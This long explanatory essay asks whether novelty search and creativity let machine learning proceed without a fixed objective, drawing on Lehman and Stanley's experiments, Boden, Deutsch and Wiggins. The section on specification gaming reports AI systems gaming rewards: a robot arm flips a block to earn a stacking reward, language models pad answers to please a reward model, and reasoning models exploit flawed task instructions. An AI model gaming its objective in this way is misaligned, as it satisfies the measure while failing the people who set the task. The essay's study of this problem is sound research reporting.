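# Learning without a task: whether creativity as a training goal escapes the need to specify an objective

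## What a task is in machine learning, and what learning without one could mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at something through exposure to data, without a programmer writing out every rule. Usually a person picks a problem and a way of scoring attempts at it, and a training procedure changes the program to improve the score. The score often fails to capture what the person wanted. Some researchers think that programs can learn without a task, guided by novelty, curiosity or creativity instead. Others think that creativity is one more task, and that somebody has to specify what counts as creative, just as they would specify what counts as winning at chess.

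Much of this dispute turns on what people mean by "task", a word with a fairly exact meaning in the field.

### Tasks, losses and rewards

The standard definition of learning comes from *Machine Learning* (1997), a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. It defines learning as improvement at some task T, by some performance measure P, from some experience E. In an example from the course notes for Seoul National University's *Machine Learning*, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won, and E is practice games the program plays against itself. A program that won no more often after a million practice games than before would not have learned in this sense, however much had changed inside it.

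Marvin Minsky's 1985 definition of learning, "making useful changes in our minds", does not mention a task. Maclin sets it beside Mitchell's in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes. "Useful" plays roughly the role of Mitchell's performance measure P, but nobody could compute it. Engineers can build on Mitchell's definition. However, as *Learning by Design* (2021) points out, people have to design and quantify T, E and P before any learning can start, and "learning" is then an optimisation problem of raising P by adding more E.

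Here, "task" means the problem and its measure together, and "objective" means the quantity that a training procedure raises or lowers. The objective can differ from the measure people use to judge the result. For example, accuracy, the share of answers a program gets right, is an obvious way to judge a program that sorts photographs. But a tiny adjustment to the program usually leaves its accuracy unchanged, so accuracy can't be used to identify which adjustments help, and engineers train on a smoother substitute. The notes for NYU's *Machine Learning Basics* warn that the best measure is not always obvious or feasible to compute.

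Two common kinds of task are regression, where the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's price of a stock, and classification, where the answer is one of a list of categories, such as which word a piece of handwriting shows. In both, a loss measures how far the program's answer is from the right one, and training means lowering that loss. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Machine learning* describes training one by starting with random weights, computing the error on the training data, changing the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating.

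When a program has to act and no one can list the right action for every moment, engineers use a reward instead, a method called reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot receives positive numbers for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative numbers for breaking it, and by trial and error it learns behaviour that earns a high total.

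The choice of objective can matter as much as the data. Suppose an insurer has three years of records for one customer, with claims of 0, 0 and 9 thousand dollars, and wants a program to learn a single number to predict a year's claims. One common loss is the squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. For a prediction of c thousand dollars, the total is 2c² + (9 − c)². Its slope is 6c − 18, so the total is lowest at c = 3. Another common loss is the absolute error, the size of the gap. For c between 0 and 9, the total is 2c + (9 − c), or 9 + c, which is lowest at c = 0.

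| Prediction | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 9 |
| 3 | 54 | 12 |
| 9 | 162 | 18 |

Both columns use the same data and learner, but squared error leads to the mean of the outcomes and absolute error to the median. An insurer setting a premium wants the mean, 3, because a company that charged nothing would lose 9 thousand dollars every three years. Someone guessing the claim in a typical year wants the median, 0, and would find 3 strange because no year has produced it. We can't tell from the records which of these people the program is for.

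This learner has one adjustable number, so the objective fully determines the answer. A network with billions of weights is a harder case because many settings of the weights can reach the same loss.

### When the objective misses the point

The insurer can at least look at both candidates and choose. For most of what people want from machines, nobody can write a formula and be confident that it captures it. The task-specification problem is the difficulty of writing an objective that, when a system pursues it, produces what the designer wanted.

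*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of learning the difficult manoeuvre of stacking, the arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. In hindsight, it is easy to see that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one.

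The learning algorithm worked correctly here, but the reward was at fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a formal version of this idea, due to Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is "hackable" if optimising it can lower the true reward, the one the designer had in mind. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. Learning the reward from human judgements instead of writing it out helps, but a model of human approval is also an objective with gaps. For example, language models have learned to give long explanations because the reward model associated length with quality.

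More capable systems still have this problem. Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. They argue that foundation models, the large models that developers train on internet-scale data, have not removed the basic difficulty and can make it worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the problem after training, when models in use exploit flaws in the instructions for the task they are given.

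Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards, so in their sense a specification remains even after the main reward is removed. They also place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and was pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways of scoring well. People admire Move 37 and complain about the flipped block because the designers wanted to win at Go but did not want the block flipped. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

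### Why training without labels still has a task

Chatbots learn from enormous amounts of unlabelled text, but this learning still has an objective. Some descriptions can suggest otherwise. *Unsupervised learning* (Graves and Clancy, 2019), an article for DeepMind, describes the approach as rewarding programs for learning about their data "without a particular task in mind". Here the phrase means that the learning should serve many later uses. The article also discusses objectives for this kind of learning, the simplest being to generate new examples of the data.

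Language models are trained on such an objective. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The training text already contains the token that came next, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. This is classification, with an input, a finite list of categories and one right answer. Its only unusual feature is that no one had to write in the answer by hand, which is why researchers call it self-supervised.

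A model trained with the same loss on the insurer's records, with 0 and 9 as two categories, learns to assign a probability of two thirds to 0 and one third to 9, which is a third result from the same data.

Models that generate images have objectives too. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) surveys the main families. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Training minimises two losses, one for errors in the rebuilt image and one that keeps the codes close to a simple distribution. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. The first is trained to make the second misclassify its images. A lecture from the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics (2023) lists "generate new samples similar to training examples" among the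 ordinary tasks of machine learning, next to game playing.

The phrase "similar to training examples" is a problem for the idea that generation amounts to creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that generative training aims for output as close to the data as possible, while creativity involves novelty, and they judge that variational autoencoders in a sense discourage novelty. A model can produce something new while learning to imitate well, but its loss does not reward it for doing so.

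### What counts as creative

Franceschelli and Musolesi count more than a hundred definitions of creativity in the literature, and the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann doubts that any of them is clear and concrete. In *What is Creativity?* (2023), he says that people formed their intuitions about creativity, and their habits of using the word, without machines in mind. But psychologists have what they call the standard definition, under which a product is creative if it is both new and valuable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Creativity*, 2023). Newness alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters may be new, and Kant remarked that there can be "original nonsense". *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) notes that valuable ideas without novelty are incremental or redundant.

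The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity) from ideas that nobody in history has had before (historical creativity). In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is creative in the psychological sense, even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Boden also requires a creative idea to be surprising, in addition to meeting the two standard conditions.

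The value condition draws more objections. Novel methods of torture or fraud seem creative but are not good. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so an ingenious torture device can meet the condition by being good as a torture device. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply with the example of an elaborate device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They would still call it creative, provided that it is new and came about in the right way. If they are right, a machine could be creative without anybody specifying what is valuable. That would shrink the specification problem, but it would give no assurance that the output is worth having.

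Boden is best known for dividing creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. The other two kinds depend on a conceptual space, Boden's term for a style of thinking with its own rules, such as tonal harmony, chess or a school of painting. Exploratory creativity finds new things that the rules already allowed. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before. Schoenberg, for example, dropped the requirement that a piece return to its home key, and Kekulé arrived at the benzene ring by giving up the assumption that organic molecules are open strings. Boden (2009) admits in *Computer Models of Creativity* that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something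 that was impossible before. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a change is deep enough to count as transformational.

For Boden, judgement is also the hard part for machines. A computer can put two ideas side by side "till Kingdom come" and can easily alter its own rules at random, but selecting the interesting results is difficult. In the evolutionary art programs Boden described in 2004, the computer varied the images and a person picked the best of each generation, because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to choose. In better-regulated domains, such as finding leaks in oil pipelines, people could state the criteria and the program applied them alone.

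Researchers now quantify both halves of the definition. *Creative Priming* (2026) measures the originality of a language model's response as its distance from a reference set of responses, and its effectiveness as its quality. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) studies models that propose research ideas along with the code to test them, and its procedure keeps a change only if it improves on the current baseline. These measures are usable, but researchers must decide which responses to compare with, what counts as quality, and which baseline to beat. The word "creativity" does not settle these choices, which are of the same kind as the insurer's but have more at stake.

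### Three things "taskless" can mean

In its weakest sense, learning without a task means that the training signal comes from the learner's own data or state, not from outside labels or targets. Next-token prediction qualifies, at least if one ignores that people wrote the text. So does learning from an intrinsic reward, which a program computes from something like its own prediction error. Both still have an objective whose formula somebody wrote, and that formula may stay the same throughout training.

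In a stronger sense, learning without a task means learning without a fixed objective. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) trace this idea through robotics and artificial life research in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. One source is an early-2000s programme to build machines that develop somewhat as children do, facing "tasks unknown at programming time". A later one is the "autotelic" agent, which generates or selects its own goals. At any moment such an agent has a goal and some way of telling whether it has reached it, but no single goal lasts for the whole of its training.

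Either of these two meanings can apply without the other. An engineer who gives a robot a different goal every week sets its targets from outside without giving it a fixed objective. Next-token prediction has a fixed objective, but its targets come from the training text itself.

In the strongest sense, learning without a task means having no objective at all, so the procedure is not raising or lowering any quantity. A network whose weights drift at random fits this description, but it is harder to describe something that fits and also learns. Under Mitchell's definition nothing could, because without a performance measure P the learner has nothing to improve at. Anyone who thinks such learning is possible needs another definition, perhaps one closer to Minsky's, and must then explain what makes the changes to the learner useful.

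The positions in this dispute rely on different meanings of learning "without a task". Advocates of novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, often say they have no objective. Their method requires only that there be no fixed objective: the algorithm always selects for difference, but what counts as different changes with everything the search has already found. The same meaning is enough for those who want models to set their own tasks. A proposal to reward creativity directly, for instance through compression progress (the bits a learner saves in describing its experience when its model improves), requires only that no target come from outside, and its formula is explicit and permanent. The claim that creativity has no specification requires the strongest meaning, that learning can proceed with no objective, or at least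 with none that anybody could state beforehand. It would be false if someone could write down an adequate objective for creativity before the creative work existed. Those who answer that creativity is just another task can accept self-made targets and changing goals, and dispute only this strongest meaning.

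## The case for searching without an objective

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman introduced novelty search in 2008 at the University of Central Florida. They had come to think that a search often fails because it aims at its goal. Their field is evolutionary algorithms, which loosely imitate natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, such as small neural networks that each steer a robot. It scores them, copies the high scorers with small random changes called mutations, and repeats this for many generations. The score, called fitness, usually measures progress towards a goal.

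### Why ambitious objectives mislead

Following fitness works as long as each small improvement brings the search nearer to the goal. But small improvements can lead to a local optimum, a candidate that no small change can improve even though far better ones exist elsewhere. An objective is deceptive when raising it step by step leads away from its highest values. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers straight apart doesn't free them. You have to push them together first, which seems to make things worse.

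A deceptive objective can describe the goal perfectly and still lead a robot away from it. "Get as close to the exit as possible" correctly describes where a robot in a maze should end up, but it can steer the robot into a dead end near the exit. The Lego-stacking robot had a different problem, because its reward failed to describe what the designers wanted.

Specialists disagree about how much deception matters. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that most ambitious objectives are deceptive, and that the more ambitious an objective is, the more deceptive it becomes. This is because the intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones, usually don't resemble what they lead to. Humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors. A breeder who wanted human intelligence and scored flatworms on it would have had no grounds for keeping the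 ones whose descendants became human. Lehman and Stanley cite John Stuart Mill, who called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble the phenomenon. A typical fitness function relies on that assumption, since it rewards candidates for looking more like the goal.

A designer could avoid the problem by rewarding the right stepping stones, but for a really ambitious goal, nobody knows what those are. Researchers have also tried keeping the population diverse, optimising several objectives at once, and making populations compete with each other so that the challenge keeps growing. Lehman and Stanley accept that these methods sometimes help, but object that they try to get better guidance from an objective that may be leading the search in the wrong direction.

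They also argue from processes that have produced remarkable things without an overall goal. Natural evolution isn't heading for any particular organism. If its goal were reproduction, most of what we admire in evolution would be a step backwards, because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells. Mathematics, art and technology have no final theory, artwork or machine that everyone is working towards. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures, people tended to find recognisable images when they were not trying to. Lehman and Stanley think that a single fixed goal could not have driven such processes, because they would have stalled if the goal was deceptive, or stopped innovating once they reached it.

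These examples are suggestive but don't settle much. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that individual mathematicians and engineers have plenty of objectives, so the history of technology shows at most that a society can do without a shared one. They also rely on the view that selection does not explain the growth of biological complexity, which they acknowledge is controversial. Part of their claim is close to true by definition. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time, and ambitious goals are more or less the ones that reasonable methods fail to reach. The diagnosis that the objective, rather than the algorithm, causes the failure is not true by definition, and an experiment can test it by keeping the algorithm and changing only the score.

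On a modest reading of the argument, people sometimes reach a goal more easily by looking for something else. The radical reading, which Lehman and Stanley call more fundamental, is that search may involve a trade-off between reaching a specific goal that is not too ambitious and discovering many interesting things that nobody anticipated or even wanted. Search may be unable to reach our most ambitious goals on purpose, so anyone who accepts this reading has to give up choosing in advance what the search will find.

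Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to human affairs in a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). FoAM's reading notes on the book, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, include a passage questioning the common belief that a society achieves worthwhile things by making them objectives and pursuing them with conviction. In *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, the mathematician Reuben Hersh (2015) took the experiments to show that the best way to make progress towards an important, difficult goal is to reward novelty. His conclusion goes further than Lehman and Stanley do in their technical papers, and experiments with simulated robots are limited evidence for it.

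### How novelty search works

In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley described the idea as a search that collects stepping stones instead of worrying about where it is heading. Novelty search does this by replacing the fitness score with a score for being different. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a behaviour measure, a list of numbers that describes what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, it could be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops. All the possible lists make up the behaviour space.
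2. The algorithm runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It gives each candidate a novelty score, which is the mean distance from its behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the candidate goes into the archive.
5. The algorithm copies and mutates the candidates with the highest scores, then returns to step 2.

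As a formula, the novelty of a candidate with behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest recorded behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on, and dist is a measure of distance that the designer chooses to suit the problem. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.

Suppose that k = 2 and that earlier robots stopped at the points (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0). A new robot that stops at (0, 1) is 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.5. One that stops at (4, 3) is 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 3.5. The algorithm is therefore more likely to breed from the second robot, wherever the exit is. The reward for any behaviour falls as the search repeats it. If the second robot enters the archive and another then stops at the same place, the newcomer is 0 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours and scores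 only 1.5.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search for novelty need not wander endlessly. First, a vast number of different networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than networks. Second, the simple behaviours run out. A two-legged robot can score highly at first by falling over in a new way, but after the search has found a few ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. In time it has to walk, even though walking was never set as an objective.

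Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), tested many versions of novelty search on six simulated mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each version. A k of 15 worked well throughout. Filling the archive with randomly chosen candidates worked better than filling it with the most novel ones, and with a small k the method did reasonably well with no archive at all. The worst version had no archive and compared each candidate with the entire current population.

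### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested their diagnosis with a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze within a fixed time. Six rangefinders measured its distance from the walls, and four other sensors indicated the rough direction of the goal. A neural network used these readings to steer and drive the robot. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with small ones and adding neurons and connections over generations.

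The experiment compared three scores, using NEAT with the same settings for each. The fitness score was higher the closer a robot finished to the goal. The novelty score was based on the squared distance between a robot's finishing position and those of other robots. The third score, a control, was assigned at random. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal before NEAT had tried 250,000 candidates.

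Lehman and Stanley used two mazes. The medium one had blind alleys that led close to the goal. In the hard one, the search had to pass through regions of much lower fitness before it could find a route. In a further experiment, they removed two of the hard maze's walls so that the robot could drive out into empty space.

| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
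| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, fitness search was as reliable as novelty search but slower, averaging 56,334 candidates before success compared with 18,274. The standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447, larger than its average. On the hard maze, novelty search needed an average of 35,109 candidates when it succeeded, while fitness search did no better than search with random scores. The paper later reports four successes for fitness search instead of three, but this does not change the conclusion.

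The hard maze is good evidence for the diagnosis. The same algorithm, NEAT, almost always failed when scored on closeness to the goal and almost always succeeded when the goal played no part in the score. A lack of variety in the population doesn't fully explain the failure, because NEAT already has a mechanism to protect variety, and scoring by closeness to the goal still led it into the maze's dead ends.

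This success depended on the maze being closed. In a closed maze, a robot that keeps hitting walls soon runs out of new places to stop, so it has to learn to steer around them. In the maze with missing walls, it can stop somewhere new by driving off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than fitness-based search.

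Novelty search can work even when there are many ways of being different. Lehman and Stanley tested this by enlarging the behaviour space of the closed hard maze. They recorded the robot's position up to 200 times along its route, rather than only where it stopped, so each behaviour was a list of 400 numbers. Novelty search solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They suggest that NEAT helped by starting with small networks, since erratic routes generally require more complicated networks and so turn up later.

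They also made the behaviour measure cruder. When they laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, novelty search still worked well on all but the coarsest grids. The slowest, a grid of 16 squares, took 117,107 candidates on average, which was still far better than fitness. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats a robot in a promising corridor the same as one in a blind alley if both are equally far from the goal.

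The size of the behaviour space seems to matter less than the skills a robot needs to do something new in it. Novelty search did well where the goal required those same skills. It did badly where novelty was easy to achieve, or where the measure didn't distinguish behaviours that could lead to the goal from dead ends.

Lehman and Stanley had designed the hard maze to be deceptive, which could have favoured novelty search. In their other 2011 paper, they generated 360 mazes at random, with shortest routes from 10 to 100 steps long. They used genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of neural networks, and gave each method ten runs on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than fitness-based or random selection, but all three methods got worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes of over 80 steps. Lehman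 and Stanley see this as tentative support for the radical reading of their argument, that beyond some level of difficulty it may be futile to aim for a specific goal from a random start. The decline also shows that novelty search is limited as a way of solving problems that somebody has chosen.

### The walking experiment

Lehman and Stanley also tried a problem that roboticists already considered difficult. A simulated robot with two legs and no torso had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could, and the attempt ended if it fell. Its control network had only two inputs, which registered whether each foot was touching the ground.

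Walking is a deceptive task because nearly all early candidates fall over. If the algorithm scores robots by distance, it selects those that fall furthest, and falling far is a poor start for learning to walk. A robot that has begun to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner, and the algorithm then discards it even though the rhythm is useful for walking.

The fitness score was the square of the distance a robot travelled. Novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass, recorded once a second. In 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for fitness search. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness search 6.8. Four fifths of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs converged on robots that took fewer than four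 steps. The networks from novelty search were also simpler, averaging about 88 connections against 273.

The margin is smaller than in the hard maze, and the comparison is less clean because the novelty score used the robot's path, second by second, while the fitness score used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley reply that fitness could not have used the path without favouring a particular style of walking. They also left out the aids that researchers usually give walking robots, such as enforced symmetry between the legs, to make the problem as hard and general as possible. The experiment therefore shows that novelty beat a plain distance score, but not how it would compare with a fitness function that an expert had carefully tuned.

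### Whether novelty is just another objective

Lehman and Stanley reject the obvious objection that novelty is itself an objective. In their field, they argue, the word has always meant a description of where in the search space evolution should go. Novelty favours no particular part of the space. It depends on what the search has already found, changes constantly, and is largely unrelated to the experiment's actual goal. They add that scientific language should help people draw distinctions, and that researchers may have neglected searches without goals because they used one word for very different incentives.

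This is fair in their sense of the word, but if an objective is any quantity that a procedure is built to increase, novelty search has one. To distinguish it from a random walk, Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, define the goal of pure novelty search as maximising ρ(x, A), where A is the archive, and note that this quantity changes as the archive grows.

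Having no fixed target still makes a practical difference. A search for fitness can stay at a local optimum forever because the score there never drops. In novelty search, the score drops as a spot gets crowded, so selection pushes the population elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley can admit that novelty is an objective in the wider sense and still keep their argument, which was about targets that people fix in advance.

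Lehman and Stanley's experiments also kept the goal. The novelty score doesn't measure whether a robot has solved the maze, so the program checked each robot against the goal and stopped when one reached it. In terms of Mitchell's definition of learning, the performance measure P was still there, and Lehman and Stanley had only stopped using it to decide which robots should breed. They described each robot by where it ended up because the task depended on location, so the goal influenced the behaviour measure too.

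### What the method gives up

In the same paper, Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is "not a panacea" and warn against concluding that it is better than searching for an objective. Nothing pushes the search to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and an ordinary objective to refine it. They also doubt that the method would suit tasks such as classification, where no walls or laws of physics restrict what a candidate can do.

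Another limitation is that new behaviors may not interest people. After solving a maze, novelty search can go on indefinitely producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Each is new, and some may have quite complex networks, but Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would be underwhelmed. They leave the gap between complexity and interesting complexity to future research.

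The evidence is mixed on whether novelty search improves evolvability, the capacity of a population to keep producing useful new variations. In theory, a method that always rewards new behaviour should favour lineages that are good at generating it, and their descendants should then adapt well to new problems. In *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation*, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search produced more evolvable candidates than fitness-based search in a maze task. It did not do so in a walking task, even though it produced better walkers. They attributed this to how easily mutations upset delicately balanced behaviour.

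Shorten and Nitschke (2014), in *How Evolvable is Novelty Search?*, tested whether populations of robot controllers could adapt to a new maze. They evolved some populations for novelty and others for fitness in relatively easy mazes. Once a population had solved its maze, they moved it to a more complex one and continued the search, again scoring for either novelty or fitness. The populations first evolved for fitness adapted better to the second maze, whichever score guided the search there.

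This result is a problem for the idea that novelty search accumulates generally useful stepping stones. It is less of a problem for the argument about deception, because the first mazes were easy, and a search that follows fitness is unlikely to get stuck in an easy maze. A defender of novelty search could accept the result and still recommend the method for problems where following fitness does get stuck.

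### Bringing the goal back in

Much of the later work tries to keep the benefits of novelty without ignoring the goal completely. The mildest way is a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate has to meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce to continue their line. In the maze with missing walls, for example, a designer could disqualify any robot that left the maze. Lehman and Stanley report that such restrictions can speed up the search when large parts of the behaviour space are uninteresting.

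A criterion can also hurt the search. Gomes and colleagues tested a version that gives a novelty score of zero to any candidate whose fitness is below the population's median, so the threshold rises as the population improves. This version did better than pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes and worse in the highly deceptive ones. One would expect this from Lehman and Stanley's argument, since a fitness threshold discards stepping stones that have low fitness.

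Gomes and colleagues tested two ways of combining novelty with fitness. One took a simple average of the two scores, and the other treated them as separate objectives and favoured candidates that no rival beat on both. Over the six mazes, both methods solved the task significantly more often than novelty alone, fitness alone or the rising threshold. The method with separate objectives also explored the mazes almost as evenly as pure novelty search. But a score weighted 75% to novelty and 25% to fitness was little better than novelty alone.

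An earlier replication, described by Lehman and Stanley, had slightly different results. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated their maze experiment in 2009 with another evolutionary algorithm and found that novelty alone was fastest, while adding fitness gave more exact solutions. Gomes and colleagues used a wider range of mazes, including some where most of the space is irrelevant to the goal and pure novelty search would be expected to waste the most effort. The results from Gomes and colleagues are evidence against dropping the goal entirely, but also against relying on it alone, since both of the best methods kept a large novelty component.

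Researchers today often use novelty in this mixed form. Liu and colleagues say that discarding the task's objective completely "can be restrictive in practical applications". Two candidates with the same recorded behaviour can perform very differently, and a pure novelty score can't distinguish between them. This is one reason for the interest in quality diversity, a family of methods for finding a collection of solutions that are both good and different from each other. Engineers have applied these and other mixed methods to robotics, reinforcement learning and design.

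Researchers are also still studying pure novelty search. Liu and colleagues look at running several related searches at once, for instance for the same robot in different environments. Separate searches waste effort by rediscovering the same things. Their method steers each search away from candidates that are too similar to those in the other searches, but lets it borrow a candidate from another search when such borrowing has proved useful. On test problems that included deceptive mazes and simulated robot control, this helped find more novel behaviours than running each search alone. They call each search a "task", although none has a goal beyond novelty.

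For problems with a goal, they use the score

w × f(x) + (1 − w) × ρ(x, A)

where f is an ordinary objective and w is a number between 0 and 1. Setting w to 1 gives a conventional search and setting it to 0 gives pure novelty search. Anywhere in between, the novelty term helps the search to leave dead ends, but somebody has to write f and decide how much it should count.

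## The case that creativity cannot be specified in advance

In a mixed score like this, somebody still has to write f, the part that measures progress. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks nobody can write f for general intelligence. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a program that thinks as people do, creating explanations that nobody gave it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that engineers who want to build an AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

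### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which people guess at theories and then look for faults in them, rather than deriving theories from evidence. Deutsch thinks this is true even of imitation. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for, because the movements alone don't reveal it. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the learner also needs ways to correct them.

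For this reason Deutsch rejects the idea that thinking is Bayesian updating, which means revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. A learner can use Bayesian updating to choose among hypotheses it already has, but not to produce a new one. A Bayesian could answer that the list of hypotheses can in principle include every possible computer program, so the learner never needs a new one. But no machine could work through that list, and picking the few entries worth trying is most of what Deutsch means by creativity.

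The next premise is that no test can specify in advance what a good explanation will be. Popper held that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth. An experiment can count against a theory, but no formula can calculate how true a theory is. In 1900, a perfect formula for scoring theories of gravity would have had to score curved spacetime highly, although no physicist had yet proposed it as an explanation of gravity.

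Deutsch then argues that objectives are also ideas, "created as part of the search and continually modified". He contrasts this with chess programs, which programmers have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 by restricting the programs' search to the lines of play most likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. Deutsch considers this a good way to build a chess program, but a person playing chess can decide halfway through to try the most interesting move instead of the winning one, invent a new game, or stop playing. An AGI would need the same freedom, which the designers of chess programs have deliberately excluded.

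Deutsch argues that an AGI would have "no specifiable functionality", meaning that there is no fixed test of whether an output is the right one for a given input. Training needs such a test. He illustrates the difficulty with a school that teaches disobedience and sets an exam in it, so that a pupil who takes the exam and passes is obeying the school.

Deutsch expects that we would recognise an AGI if we saw one, but doubts that this would help anyone build one. Suppose a program practised conversation with human judges, and its makers kept the versions that left the judges unsure for longest whether they were talking to a person. Deutsch sees no reason to think that successive versions would get closer to being a person. Lehman and Stanley's flatworm breeder has the same problem, since the steps that lead to something may not resemble it.

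In Deutsch's view, a mind has many objectives and keeps changing them, and nobody could state them before the mind exists. Taken strictly, his conclusion also excludes novelty search, because the formula for novelty stays the same throughout the search.

### A model of mind that finds its own goals

Some researchers have tried to describe a mind of this kind in enough detail to build it. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins calls his attempt Information Dynamics of Thinking, or IDyOT. Wiggins (2018), in *Creativity, information, and consciousness*, treats the mind as an organ that tries to use information efficiently. It constantly predicts what it will perceive next and regularly reorganises its memories to take up less room.

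Wiggins and Sanjekdar (2019), in *Learning and Consolidation as Re-representation*, set out the mathematics. The information content of an event, such as the next note of a melody, is the same as the loss in next-token prediction, with the logarithm taken to base 2:

h = −log₂ p

A note with a probability p of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and a more surprising one with a probability of 1/64 carries 6. IDyOT searches for a representation of its experience that lowers the average of h while keeping the distinctions that matter. Without the second condition, the system could lower the average by discarding those distinctions. For example, storing four equally common notes under four symbols takes 2 bits per note, while storing them all as "note" takes 0 bits but makes the tune impossible to recover.

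Reorganising memories also changes what they mean to the system. Wiggins and Sanjekdar connect this to the old idea that creative people let a problem incubate before inspiration comes. The reorganisation would be the incubation, and noticing its result would be the inspiration.

*Computational creativity beyond machine learning* (Toivonen, 2020) contrasts IDyOT with classification and regression. A program that classifies handwriting can only output a letter from its list, even when it is given a squiggle that nobody has drawn before, so its response to a new situation is always familiar. This fits classification better than regression, since a regression model can output a number it has never seen, although the output is always a number. Toivonen accepts that models which generate text, music or images often produce something new, but says that they share the classifier's goal of responding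 appropriately to the data they receive.

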